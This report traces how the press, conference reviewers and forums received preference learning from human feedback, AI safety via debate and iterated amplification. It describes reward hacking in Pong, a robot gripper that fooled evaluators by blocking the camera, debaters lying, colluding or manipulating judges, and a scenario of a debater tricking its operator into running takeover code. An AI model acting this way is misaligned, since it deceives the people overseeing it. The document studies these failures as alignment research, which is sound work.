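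According to the paper's abstract, humans gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment. Christiano and colleagues gave a figure of about 0.1 percent in the conference version, as did DeepMind in its post. The backflip was closer to the higher figure, because 900 pairs of clips make between 30 minutes and an hour of footage, or roughly 1 percent of 70 hours.

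The announcements could easily mislead readers about who had taught the system. DeepMind's post said that 30 minutes of feedback from a "non-expert" was enough in some cases, and gave backflips as an example of what the system could learn. Contractors supplied most of the human feedback on the standard tasks, after reading one or two sentences of instructions. But the researchers themselves judged the clips for the backflip and the other new behaviours, as they stated in the paper. The experiment showed that someone who understood the system could teach it a backflip in an hour, but not whether a non-expert could.

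### Two disclosed failures

The first failure came from an experiment in which Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training and none afterwards. In Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless, identical rallies.

Leike and colleagues called this reward hacking. They explained that an agent that keeps exploring reaches situations on which nobody has given feedback, so the reward model has to estimate their value without it. If the estimate is too high, the agent learns to seek out those situations. Continued feedback helps because people see the strange behaviour in the next pair of clips and can vote against it.

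OpenAI's post described a second failure. A robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so it only looked to evaluators as if the robot was holding the object. The people comparing clips chose what looked like a grasp, and the reward model learned their choices correctly. More feedback from the same camera angle would only have reinforced this behavior. OpenAI addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, but someone had to notice the problem first.

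The researchers had introduced human judges to avoid the trouble with written scores, such as the one the CoastRunners boat exploited, but the gripper exploited a human judge. The Pong rallies appeared in the paper and in DeepMind's post, and the gripper appeared in OpenAI's post, so a reporter who read only one announcement would have seen only one of the failures.

### The backflip in the press

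The Verge published *This backflipping noodle has a lot to teach us about AI safety* a day after the research came out. The article opened with the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips turns everything on Earth into them. It then explained the method clearly, comparing it to an eye test in which an optician keeps asking whether the next lens is better or worse.

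It was also the only article discussed here to quote an outside researcher. Markus Wulfmeier, a roboticist at Oxford, said that a programmer could define the goal more quickly for some simple tasks, but he considered the paper "a small step in the right direction". His reservation was reasonable, although OpenAI had found human feedback quicker for the backflip. The article listed an arm picking up a ball among the tasks the method had handled, but the only grasping arm in the two blog posts was the one that had fooled its evaluators.

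The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* had a sober headline and described the robot as a "bendy lamp post". It explained how a person chooses between two clips and interviewed Amodei, who said the results so far were limited to very simple environments. He suggested that people might teach more in less time if they could give feedback in words or point to the part of the screen that showed good behaviour. The article named writing and technical support among possible uses, and both later became common uses of chatbots trained with human feedback.

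The Register came closest to reporting the gripper example. It quoted OpenAI's warning that the algorithm is only as good as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct, but it stopped there. In the next sentence, OpenAI said that agents may learn to trick their evaluators, and it then gave the gripper as an example. A reader of the article would have concluded that a confused evaluator gives less helpful feedback, which is a much milder problem than an agent tricking its evaluator.

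Wired also interviewed Amodei, and several other outlets based their stories on its article. One was Patel's piece for the science site Inverse, *Google and Elon Musk's Open A.I. Tag-Team Against an A.I. Rebellion*. Patel mentioned the 900 human judgments but did not explain that people were choosing between two clips. The piece also contrasted 45 minutes of learning from people with two hours of conventional reinforcement learning. OpenAI's researchers had actually spent those two hours writing a reward function, so Patel presented a saving in human work as faster learning by the robot.

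TechRadar had joked about a robot army in 2016. Its later article, *Teaching machines not to cheat is the latest project of Google DeepMind*, had a calmer headline, followed by the subheading "Less cheating, fewer Skynets". The article took the example of scrambling an egg from the research but reversed the solution, saying that people have to keep adding rewards for even cooking, seasoning and the absence of shell. Christiano and colleagues had used the egg to show why such a list is hard to write, and their method makes the list unnecessary.

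Engadget's article opened with robots that might "exterminate or subjugate the entire human race". It explained reward hacking well, comparing it to shoving everything on the floor into a closet and calling the room clean. It described the remedy vaguely, saying that trainers gave "positive feedback" when the AI solved a problem the way they wanted. It ended with the hope that such work would stop machines from becoming smart enough to destroy humanity, although the method does not limit how capable an agent becomes.

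Axios ran a short summary of Wired's story. Its description of people rating the AI's performance in place of a complicated reward function was correct but incomplete. iDrop News ran one of the most alarming headlines, *Google DeepMind and OpenAI Team up to Prevent Robot Revolt*, but the article gave one of the better explanations. It described contractors comparing short clips and noted how much human time the method required.

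| Outlet | Robot uprising in the headline or opening | Explanation of the method | The gripper or Pong failure | Outside critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Verge | Human extinction in the opening, to illustrate badly stated goals | Clear, with the two clips | No | Yes |
| The Register | No | Clear, with the two clips | No, but a caveat about evaluators | No |
| iDrop News | Yes | Clear, with the two clips | No | No |
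| Patel (Inverse) | Yes | Partial: verdicts but no comparison | No | No |
| Axios | Milder: AI that never works against humanity's interest | Partial: people rate the AI | No | No |
| Engadget | Yes | Vague | No | No |
| TechRadar | Skynet in a subheading | Wrong | No | No |

The tone of a headline was therefore a poor guide to the article. In the clearest example, AI Business ran the same passages as The Register, including the bendy lamp post, under the headline *OpenAI & DeepMind Team Up on AI Regulation*, although the research had nothing to do with regulation.

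The failures these articles left out mattered more than their headlines. Patel and iDrop News both retold the boat race, crediting Wired, as an example of what goes wrong when people write reward functions by hand, then presented human feedback as the answer. Neither mentioned that agents in the same project had also exploited a learned score and a human judge.

The drawback reporters usually mentioned, if they mentioned one, was the human time involved. Engadget called the feedback "much too time consuming", The Register said harder tasks could become expensive, and The Verge listed time first among the method's "big downsides". The laboratories had encouraged this concern by saying in both their posts that the amount of feedback had to come down. But Christiano and colleagues had also calculated the cost for an Atari game. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours, or $36 at the US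 minimum wage, while a day of computing cost about $25. They concluded that further savings on feedback would soon bring little benefit, because the computing already cost almost as much. Cost was not a serious objection, at least for the tasks in the paper. The reporters' concern was more justified for longer tasks, such as cooking a meal, which nobody can judge from a two-second clip.

### "Less scary and a lot saner"

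In a remark to Wired that Axios quoted, Amodei summed up how he wanted people to see the work. He said that people worried about bad outcomes should study the "relatively mundane things that go wrong in AI systems today", which seemed to him "less scary and a lot saner" than talking about a problem "that we might have in 50 years". He had made much the same case for *Concrete Problems* the summer before.

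iDrop News printed only the first half of the remark. It placed the quotation directly after a sentence about a future in which superintelligent machines are a reality, so Amodei seemed to be recommending the research as preparation for that future. The missing half was where he distanced himself from that way of talking.

The researchers themselves had linked the work to long-term danger. Christiano and colleagues cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in their introduction when mentioning recent concerns about machines whose objectives differ from human values. OpenAI wrote that the two laboratories would keep collaborating on topics that "touch on long-term AI safety". Amodei recommended working on the danger by starting with small failures that researchers can reproduce. That approach is harder to put in a headline than a rebellion, and it makes little sense to readers who are never told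 what the small failures were.

The association continued in December 2017, when Fortune covered DeepMind's grid-world tests under a headline about whether AI can "Break Free and Kill Us All". Near the end, the article mentioned the preference-learning work as a sign that "a little human feedback along the way" might help keep AI safe.

### What the conference reviewers thought

Specialists complained instead that the idea was not new. NeurIPS published three reviews of the paper by Christiano and colleagues. One reviewer called it a trivial extension of earlier methods for learning from preferences. Another found the contribution "rather incremental" and was less enthusiastic if the main advance was using a neural network and moving to harder tasks. The third recommended acceptance and expected the paper to "get a lot of attention from the community".

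The two sceptics were right about the history, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that they followed the same basic approach as work from 2012 and 2014. The earlier systems had handled robots with four degrees of freedom, meaning four independent ways to move, and relied on hand-picked features of the task. The new system handled dozens of degrees of freedom and learned Atari games from screen images. People also compared short clips instead of whole attempts, as they had in the earlier work. The team collected about a hundred times as many comparisons using less than ten times as much human time.

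The paper contained little new theory, so readers looking for theory could call it a small advance. It mattered more to engineers deciding whether to try the method, because it showed that the method worked with the learning algorithms of the time and cost tens of dollars.

The reviewer who had called the work incremental also questioned one of its results. In some robot tasks, agents trained on 1,400 artificial comparisons, which a program had computed from the true reward, did slightly better than agents that received the true reward directly. The reviewer found this highly unexpected, since comparisons contain less information than the reward they come from. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the reward model gives some credit to any behaviour that usually leads to reward, which makes learning easier. The reviewer was not satisfied with that explanation.

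The reviewer who favoured acceptance also suspected that a person choosing between two clips may prefer the one that looks more promising, even if the agent hasn't achieved anything in it yet. The people judging Enduro did this when they favoured cars that were getting close to overtaking, and in that game it helped. But a reward model trained on such choices may reflect both people's goals and their guesses about what will work, and the reviewer wanted to know how closely the learned reward matched the real one.

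### "Black magic" on LessWrong

On LessWrong, a user called cousin_it was very impressed by the work but complained that it still involved a lot of "black magic", and quoted a passage of neural network settings from the paper. The settings included a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) that shrank on a schedule of 80 million steps, although training stopped after 50 million, and input images of exactly 84 by 84 pixels. The user asked how much of this was necessary and how much anyone could work out from first principles.

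Christiano replied that the goal was to turn an AI that works into one that also does what people want. On that view, the settings are not a problem because they can be copied from the AI that already works. He also thought almost any reasonable network design would have worked.

Amodei added that the team had taken a typical reinforcement learning system and added human feedback, mostly without changing the existing settings. One exception was the exploration bonus, which they had to raise because an agent needs to explore more when its reward function is changing. The reward model also had some settings, and the team reported in the paper what happened when they altered or removed parts of the method. He agreed that simpler designs were desirable, including for safety, and suggested replacing fixed settings with ones that adapt to the data.

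The paper supports Amodei's account of the agent, but the reward model involved more improvisation. Christiano and colleagues listed several additions that had helped in early experiments, including the allowance for random answers and the averaging of several models. They also kept adjusting a penalty on complicated solutions so that the model's error on unfamiliar comparisons stayed between 1.1 and 1.5 times its error on familiar ones, a range that no theory predicts. Christiano's reply does not fully cover the reward model, because there was no earlier working AI to copy it from.

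Another commenter said that some settings, like the learning rate, are crucial and can only be found by experiment, while others, like the image size, just happened to work. In another reply, a commenter argued that worrying about neural networks missed the paper's point, which was that the algorithms that actually work can be steered in a safer direction.

The user cousin_it took the answers well and called the work the most hopeful thing they had seen in AI for years. They explained that they had worked on the mathematics of decision theory, and that the mathematics in this paper was too foreign for them to join in. The objection was therefore partly about who would be able to contribute to alignment research from then on. For years, much of the discussion on the site had concerned idealised agents and proofs, but this promising result depended on experience with training neural networks.

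The exchange did not mention the gripper, which later became a standard example on LessWrong of a system that learns to exploit the mistakes of the people rating it.

### A modest showing among programmers

Programmers on Hacker News showed moderate interest. Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN*, a tally of submissions about the company, lists the announcement at 78 points, the seventeenth-highest score among 35 OpenAI posts from 2017. A January post about using the video game Grand Theft Auto V to train agents got 805 points, and an August post about OpenAI's bot for the game Dota 2 got 510. OpenAI's follow-up on preference learning, "Gathering Human Feedback", got 4 points.

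Points are a poor measure of what programmers thought of the method, and they are even less reliable as a predictor of later influence. Proximal Policy Optimization, the algorithm OpenAI later used to apply preference learning to language models, got 35 points that July.

Some readers were interested in the method for reasons unrelated to safety. In *DeepMind and OpenAI's "Learning from Human Preferences"*, a thread on a forum for players of the board game Go, the opening post suggested using it to build weaker bots or teaching bots for beginners who were afraid to face other people. The same player also imagined bots with a chosen style, perhaps closer to a professional's. This was a sound reading of the paper, because training a Go program only to win does not teach it to be a pleasant opponent, and people can recognise a pleasant opponent more easily than they can define one.

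Others were put off by the human labour. In January 2021, one blogger recalled reacting to the paper by Christiano and colleagues with "Ugh" and skipping it at first. Relying on people had seemed a step backwards from systems that teach themselves, and a reminder of the years spent labelling data by hand. The blogger changed their mind after reading more about how hard it is to specify a goal correctly, and now called the paper "a big deal" that was easy to underestimate.

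## What did the first audiences make of AI safety via debate?

The robot gripper that fooled its evaluators in 2017 showed a limit of preference learning, which is that people can only reward what they can judge. On 3 May 2018, Irving and colleagues announced a proposal for tasks that people can't judge directly. Two AI systems would argue over the answer to a question, each pointing out flaws in what the other said, and a person would pick the winner. OpenAI also released an online game in which three people could try this with a photograph of a cat or a dog. The game helped get the idea into the press, but it also led one outlet to report nearly the opposite of what the researchers had proposed.

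### The rules

In its simplest version, the debate that Irving and colleagues described has five steps:

1. Both agents see the same question.
2. Each agent gives an answer. The two answers may be identical.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent said the most useful true thing.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and training adjusts each agent to win more often.

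Both agents can be copies of one neural network that plays against itself, which is how DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go. A reward model trained on people's verdicts, as in the 2017 work, could replace the human judge in most rounds. After training, a user needs only the answer from step 2. The debate is meant to improve that answer, because an agent that expects a capable opponent should open with an answer that survives attack.

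"AI safety via debate" uses the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The agents follow a single line of argument instead of listing everything that matters about both places, and if both play well, the result is evidence of how the other possible arguments would have ended.

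The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a lying agent will lose to an equally capable opponent, and honesty is the best strategy. Irving and colleagues considered it an open empirical question whether the claim holds for human judges, and thought the answer might vary by setting.

### Why a weak judge might be enough

"AI safety via debate" also gave a mathematical reason for hope from complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory a computer needs to solve different kinds of problem. The paper replaced the human judge with a program that has to finish in polynomial time, so the number of steps may grow like a fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³, but may not double with every extra symbol. Such a program resembles a person who can follow a short argument but can't search through all possible arguments.

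The judge can settle more problems as it gets more help:

- **No help.** The judge can solve only the problems in a class named P, those that a program can solve in polynomial time.
- **One agent.** The judge can also handle NP, the class of problems with solutions that are easy to check once somebody has found them. Filling in a large sudoku is hard, but checking a completed one is easy.
- **Two agents in debate.** If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, the judge can reach PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers believe it is much larger than NP, and it includes working out who wins from a given position in Go, if the game has a limit on turns.

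Let H be the judge's verdict on a question q, where 1 means yes. With one agent, the answer is yes if there is some statement x with H(q, x) = 1. With two, the answer is yes if there is some x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every reply y the opponent could make. Each further turn adds another "there is some" or "for every", as in a board game, where a good move must hold up against every reply.

Irving and colleagues illustrated debate with the problem of counting prime numbers. For a small example, suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but the judge can only add numbers and test one number at a time for primality.

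1. Alice has to divide her total, so she claims four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob challenges the second claim.
2. She claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob again challenges the second claim.
3. She claims that there is one prime in the pair 13 and 14 and one in the pair 15 and 16. Bob challenges the second pair.
4. She has to name a prime in that pair and picks 15. The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

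Each challenge halves the range, so a dispute about the number of primes up to a billion would take about 30 challenges. The judge never learns how to count primes. But Bob has to know the correct count for every range, so the two agents need to be about equally capable.

The theorem assumes perfect debaters and a judge program chosen to suit the problem. Irving and colleagues called it an analogy and did not expect practical learning algorithms to solve everything in PSPACE. Human judges also make mistakes, and most questions people care about don't split into halves whose answers can be added together.

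### Four or six pixels of a digit

*AI safety via debate* used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, for its experiment because AI systems could not yet argue well in words. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few of its non-black pixels, picked at random. It was right 59.4 percent of the time with six pixels and 48.2 percent with four.

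In the debate, two programs could see the whole digit. One had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. Both named their digits at the start and took turns revealing pixels, and the judge then chose the named digit that fitted better. In a version that was harder for the honest player, the liar did not have to name a digit and won whenever the judge guessed wrong.

| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar names no digit | Debate, liar names a digit first |
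|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the lying debater commit to a claim in advance accounts for about half of the improvement with six pixels and more than two-thirds with four. Irving and colleagues saw this as a sign of why short debates can work, since a fixed claim leaves fewer arguments to cover.

Most of the successful lies were 8s and 9s, possibly because the rules let players reveal only non-black pixels. An honest player could not point to a black spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

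A search program with full access to the judge chose each debater's pixels, trying 10,000 continuations before each choice, so neither debater had learned to debate. The experiment therefore measured how much honesty helps when both sides play almost perfectly, but not whether training would make agents honest.

### A cat or a dog

In the public game, people played the two debaters and the judge. Only the debaters could see the photograph. They could say whatever they liked and draw rectangles, which the judge saw on a blank background. Each debater could also reveal one pixel, and the judge could be sure only of what those pixels showed.

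Suppose Alice truthfully says that the picture shows a cat and that a small rectangle marks its green eye. Bob is arguing that the picture shows a dog, so he says the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would continue to the top or bottom of the rectangle. They argue over smaller and smaller details until they disagree about a single pixel, and Alice reveals it.

When OpenAI's researchers played the debate game informally, the honest player usually won. The researchers normally limited how fast the judge could ask questions, to be fair to the liar, because inventing a detailed lie is hard.

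Neither test involved machines arguing in words in front of a person. The digit programs could not use words or misreport a pixel. People could lie freely in the cat game, but they may be more reluctant or slower to lie than a machine. Any dispute about a photograph can also eventually be settled by checking pixels, while no single checkable fact settles whether a policy is fair.

It was easy to miss that the digit experiment had no human judge. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), the interviewer stopped Irving to ask whether the judge was a human. Irving said it was "just a classifier trained to do a bad job", and added that debate in natural language mattered more. Researchers later held such debates between language models, as in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024).

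### Three articles

The first reports came out within days and, unlike several in 2017, none opened with a robot uprising. In *How can we be sure AI will behave?*, an article for MIT Technology Review, Knight (2018) mentioned the films *Ex Machina* and *Her* only to say that such deceptive machines were still a long way off. He also asked three academics who had not worked on the proposal what they thought of it.

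Vincent Conitzer of Duke University found "AI safety via debate" promising but early. Ariel Procaccia, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, called it interesting but suspected a contradiction. He said that agents may need a good grasp of human values before they can debate questions of value in terms a person can follow, so the approach was "arguably putting the cart before the horse". Iyad Rahwan of the MIT Media Lab warned about circular arguments and pointed out that nobody yet knew how to automate argument in natural language.

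Rahwan's second point was correct in 2018, and Irving and colleagues had made it themselves. Procaccia's objection is harder to assess. The agents would learn from the judge's verdicts, so they could come to understand human values during training. But an agent that understands what people value also knows what they would like to hear, and training rewards it for winning.

Steven Melendez wrote the fullest account, for the business magazine Fast Company. Low (2018) reproduced it on his blog in *The Reason Data Scientists Think Artificial Intelligence Systems Should Debate Each Other*. Melendez began with ordinary failures, including image software that detected sheep in empty fields. He gave the six-pixel results with and without debate, explained the cat game correctly, and reported that human judges might be biased and that debate might need more computing power. Amodei told him that debates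 in text were already possible, "but they won't be very good".

The only outside critic in Melendez's article was Janelle Shane, who had found the imaginary sheep and wrote about such errors on her website, AI Weirdness. She wondered whether training would produce "demagogue algorithms" that win by exploiting people's emotions. Irving said that an agent claiming to see a sheep would have to point to it, and the human would see that it wasn't there. That works for sheep because the judge can look at the picture, but Shane was thinking of arguments that a judge can't check that way.

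The Next Web's *OpenAI's Debate Game teaches you and your friends how to lie like robots* (2018) focused on the game and quoted nobody. Its first sentence claimed that the game teaches machines to argue and lie to get what they want. Only people played the game, and no machine learned anything from it. The article also said that debaters reveal rectangular parts of the picture, although the judge sees only the rectangles' outlines. Further down, it correctly explained that the aim was to let a judge with less information make good decisions.

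The headline had some basis, because a coin toss in the game does force one player to lie. Irving and colleagues assigned a liar in both tests to see whether honesty won. This made debate easy to demonstrate, but it also made it look like training in deception. In the proposal itself, both agents choose their own answers and may agree, and the paper has a section titled "No one is forced to lie". Someone who had only played the game would not have known this.

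Knight and Melendez changed the idea more subtly, both presenting debate mainly as a way to get an AI system to justify its decisions to a person. The researchers did want arguments that people could follow, but they proposed debate as a training method, after which the system could answer without debating. Years later, when language models could argue in words, Quanta Magazine still called the idea "as simple as it is outlandish".

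### The researchers' own doubts

"AI safety via debate" lists ten "Reasons to worry", which critics could use as a starting point. The first is that people may believe whatever they want to hear. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, the other has only one line of argument to change the judge's mind. Irving and colleagues suggested using several judges, choosing better ones, or training them.

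One worry is that the judge may not understand the material. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice says that the first mistake is in a particular lemma on page 1,729. The agents would have to narrow the dispute to a single step of logic that a layperson could check without knowing what the terms mean. They expected this example to leave readers uneasy. Many questions also require weighing several kinds of evidence together, and a debate examines only one at a time.

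Training could fail even with a perfect judge. Both agents might learn to be honest, then forget how to catch lies because they no longer meet any. One of them might then start lying again and win for a while. Debate might also need so much computing power that developers prefer a less safe method that uses less of it.

The last worry on the list is "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" Irving and colleagues had tried to make the game less adversarial, but this seemed to make the problem worse. If both agents earn a reward for appearing honest, they can agree on a consistent set of lies, and neither has a reason to expose the other. The researchers added that ordinary reinforcement learning agents can already learn to fool their reward functions, and cited OpenAI's post about the boat race.

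### Objections on LessWrong

On LessWrong, the discussion was more technical, and the researchers took part. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor, praised the idea and the long list of worries, then raised several more. Irving had no account on the site, so Dai posted Irving's replies.

Dai found the holiday example unrealistic because a good debater would not raise the passport problem knowing that there was an easy reply. Dai also asked what a debate would look like if honesty was the best strategy and both agents gave the same answer. Irving shared Dai's dissatisfaction. He said that once both agents have given the same true answer, the rest of the debate doesn't matter, but that it was necessary to study whether agents might settle on the same slightly wrong answer.

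Irving and colleagues wanted short statements partly to guard against manipulation, because they thought a single sentence was unlikely to take control of somebody's mind. Dai objected that short debates favour answers that are easy to defend briefly. For example, an agent writing software can quickly show that its program is small and fast, but may not have room to explain why the design is good. Irving agreed that this bias exists, but said it could also be described as a bias towards answers people can be confident of. He thought the important question was whether it would produce misleading answers or only less precise ones.

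Dai also explained how an honest agent could lose when its case rests on many weak pieces of evidence. Suppose Alice, the honest agent, offers ten pieces and says how confident she is in each. Even if she is right on average, she will be overconfident about roughly half of them. Bob can choose five, spend twice as long on each as she did, and attack the one she overstated most. A co-author, evidently Christiano, was fairly optimistic about finding a fix and suggested training a model to predict how a debate about each smaller point would end.

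The co-author was less optimistic about manipulation. "AI safety via debate" suggested that if Alice tried to manipulate the judge, Bob could win by pointing it out. Dai asked how anyone could know that Bob would spot the trick and explain it before it worked. "I'm not sold on debate as a defense against this kind of attack," the co-author answered. When Dai asked whether the paper's wording was more optimistic than his own view, the co-author said it was a compromise, though not far from what he thought.

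A different commenter raised the problem of private information. If a supplier claims that its product contains baby unicorns, a rival who has never seen the factory can't disprove it. AI debaters may start with the same public information, but Alice could run a long calculation beforehand and lie about the result, and Bob would have no time to repeat it. In replying to the comparison with human debates, the same co-author mentioned the paper's idea of letting each agent see the other's internal activations, the numbers its network computes as it works. Bob could then notice flaws that Alice had deliberately introduced, though he would still have to convince the judge.

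A user called gworley went through the paper section by section and concluded that debate was unlikely to be useful for alignment. At the start, gworley admitted to being biased by work on a rival proposal, in which one agent argues both sides and then combines them. gworley's main complaint was that agents commit to an answer before they hear any arguments. In the paper's vacation example, Alice proposes Alaska and her opponent proposes Bali. If the discussion of Bali makes Alice realise that Hawaii would be better than either, she can't switch without losing.

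Irving and colleagues had used the same Hawaii example and agreed that Alice should lose. But they were interested in what agents do after long training, when an agent that knows about Hawaii should begin with it. This answers the complaint if the agents are already strong, but not if two mediocre agents discover something during the debate that neither knew at the start. The critic skipped the experiments as irrelevant and ended with slightly more confidence in iterated amplification, the related OpenAI proposal.

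The user Vaniver played the cat game several times. In one round, Vaniver had the honest role and argued that the animal was a cat because it had tortoiseshell colouring, which dogs can't have. This was a strong argument, but a judge who knew little about animals would have had to take it on trust, and a liar could have invented a similar fact that no pixel would disprove.

Pixels were less useful than Vaniver had expected. One pixel can't show whether an animal has whiskers. In a photograph of a black cat, the players could agree that a spot was dark and still disagree about whether it was the nose or the chest. Others played a game at Vaniver's office with an ambiguous drawing. One player saw a cat and the other a dog, but both thought they had to lie, so each argued for the animal that the other saw. Vaniver pointed out that they would still have disagreed if both had argued honestly,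 and there would have been no liar to find.

Dai thought some of this would disappear if debaters had to state exact colour values instead of impressions. Vaniver answered that listing values only works when the judge has plenty of time and can interpret them without help. Vaniver was still more optimistic about debate after playing, but worried that it worked on toy examples because they were toys. Shah (2018) highlighted the post in *The Alignment Newsletter #6*. He said he had at first found it "quite unintuitive" how a debate selects one path through all the possible arguments, and thought concrete examples like Vaniver's would have helped.

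### A call for social scientists

Many of these objections depended on whether people are good enough judges, which machine-learning researchers had no training in testing. Askell, a philosopher at OpenAI, gave a talk in London in 2018 on what social science could contribute. She and Irving then published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* on 19 February 2019.

Irving and Askell guessed that debate helps only judges who reason well enough to pass some threshold. A judge who can follow an argument and correct a bias once somebody points it out would reach better answers with debate than without it. A judge who welcomes arguments that flatter a prejudice would do worse, because the debaters would learn to supply them. Irving and Askell did not know on which side of the threshold most people fall.

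Irving and Askell proposed testing debate with people in place of the AI debaters, so that research would not have to wait for better language models. The experimenters would choose questions with known answers, make one debater lie, and see whether the honest one could convince a judge who did not know the answer. Debaters would need practice, because honesty might beat beginners and still lose to skilled liars. The two also hoped to find or train "superjudges", an idea inspired by research that had identified amateurs with an unusual talent for forecasting world events.

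They were now more critical of OpenAI's own game. A judge could ruin it by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. This is easy for an honest player and hard for a liar, so the honest player would win, but a machine might not find it hard to lie that quickly. They did not want to run a full version without designing it more carefully.

"AI safety via debate" also reported an informal debate about theoretical computer science that the liar won. The layperson present had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never realised it. This showed that an honest expert can lose without the liar doing anything especially clever, a danger the cat game had not suggested. In a second debate, a judge could ask questions throughout.

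VentureBeat's *OpenAI: Social science, not just computer science, is critical for AI* quoted only the paper and left out the debate that the liar had won. The article said the human debaters would argue about "whatever questions they like", although much of Irving and Askell's paper was about how hard it is to choose suitable questions. It also reported a workshop at Stanford and OpenAI's plan to hire social scientists. Packt Hub, a site for developers, also quoted the appeal for collaboration.

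Some readers took the title more broadly than the work required. A computational cognitive scientist later wrote that the field needed only a few people who could both program and run large experiments on human subjects, and estimated at most two such openings a year.

OpenAI ran some of the proposed experiments. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work from the second half of 2019 on how people can get correct answers from experts who know more than they do. The debaters argued about physics puzzles that confuse most people. Free-form debates did not work very well, even with intelligent, motivated judges, because the dishonest player could avoid a difficult question by calling it ambiguous and changing the subject.

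### A debater that manipulates its judge

*The “AI Debate” Debate*, a forum post of 2 July 2020, warned that a very capable debater could win without arguing well, by tricking the human operator into running code that takes over the world and then declares that debater the winner. The post treated judges who fail to follow an argument as a less serious danger, since people could keep adjusting the rules until debate worked or give up on it.

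The danger depends on how far ahead an agent plans. An agent that cares only about the operator's next message probably has no use for such a scheme, according to the post, but one that plans over many messages might. An opponent offers limited protection because both debaters have the same incentive. The author compared them to two people shooting at one basketball hoop from opposite sides. Their shots may collide for a while, but eventually one is likely to go in.

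The post suggested starting with very short debates and slowly lengthening them until they become useful. The author preferred to seal the human judge in a room and end the debate when the judge leaves. Code the judge runs afterwards can't change the result, so the debaters gain nothing from it.

A commenter the author called Paul, evidently Christiano, replied that safety alone was not enough. If debate gives weaker answers than a malicious AI system can produce, people can't use them to protect themselves from that system. And if an AI is able to kill its operator to win a debate, he wrote, "probably someone else's AI has already killed you to take your money". The author thought the leading project might be several months ahead, long enough for a weaker but safe system to be useful. Christiano expected many other groups to have valuable AI systems well before anyone built one that could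 kill its operator.

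## How far did amplification and recursive reward modelling travel beyond specialist forums?

OpenAI proposed iterated amplification in October 2018 and DeepMind proposed recursive reward modelling that November, each as an alternative to debate for tasks that people can't judge unaided. Alignment researchers argued about both at length, and Christiano had already paid $10,000 for criticism of his approach. Among programmers, the only response found was a modest Hacker News score for OpenAI's post.

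### How iterated amplification works

Christiano and colleagues' 2018 paper on amplification used the example of a city choosing between two designs for a public transport system. People may judge such plans poorly, and an AI system that learned from how the designs turned out would wait ten years for each new piece of data. But a person can split the question into smaller ones about which design is more useful, what each costs, and what could go wrong. These can be split again, down to matters such as average waiting times.

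The method needs a person, called H, and a model, called X, that answers questions. Together, H and several copies of X should do better than X alone. Training repeats four steps:

1. H receives a question and asks a smaller one that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of X answers. H can ask a fixed number of these smaller questions.
3. H combines the replies into an answer to the original question.
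4. X trains on the original question and the combined answer, and so learns to produce in one go what previously took the whole team.

The improved X then answers the smaller questions in the next round, so H can take on harder ones. To save H's time, a second model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, and it supplies X's training examples.

Unlike a game of Go, the city's question has no external score, so how good an answer is depends only on how H weighs cost against convenience. Christiano and colleagues hoped that X would learn those value judgements along with the skill.

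A small version of one of the test tasks shows a single round. Eight people pass parcels by a fixed rule: 1 passes to 3, 3 to 6, 6 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 8, 8 to 4, 4 to 7, and 7 to 1. X can already work out who holds a parcel after two passes, and is now asked who holds person 1's parcel after four.

1. H asks who holds person 1's parcel after two passes. X answers 6.
2. H asks who would hold a parcel two passes after it left person 6. X answers 5.
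3. H gives 5 as the final answer.
4. X trains on the question about four passes and the answer 5.

After many such examples, with different passing rules, X can answer four-pass questions without help. H can then combine two four-pass answers to answer an eight-pass question, and the number of passes keeps doubling in this way. Mistakes also build up. If X gets 95 percent of two-pass questions right and its mistakes are independent, about 90 percent of the combined answers will be right. Christiano and colleagues saw a slight loss of accuracy from one level to the next.

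### Five toy tasks

The full parcel task had up to 64 positions and 63 passes. It was one of five, all of them puzzles with a definite answer:

| Task | What X had to work out | Times X's training drew on H |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after many moves | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | The value of a variable defined through other variables | 6,000 |
| Union find | The label that belongs to a whole group of linked points | 20,000 |
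| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of all values that match a pattern | 10,000 |

A model trained with amplification learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. Amplification used none of the tens of millions of correct answers that ordinary training took. It used thousands of examples of how to split a problem, and needed about twice as much computing per question.

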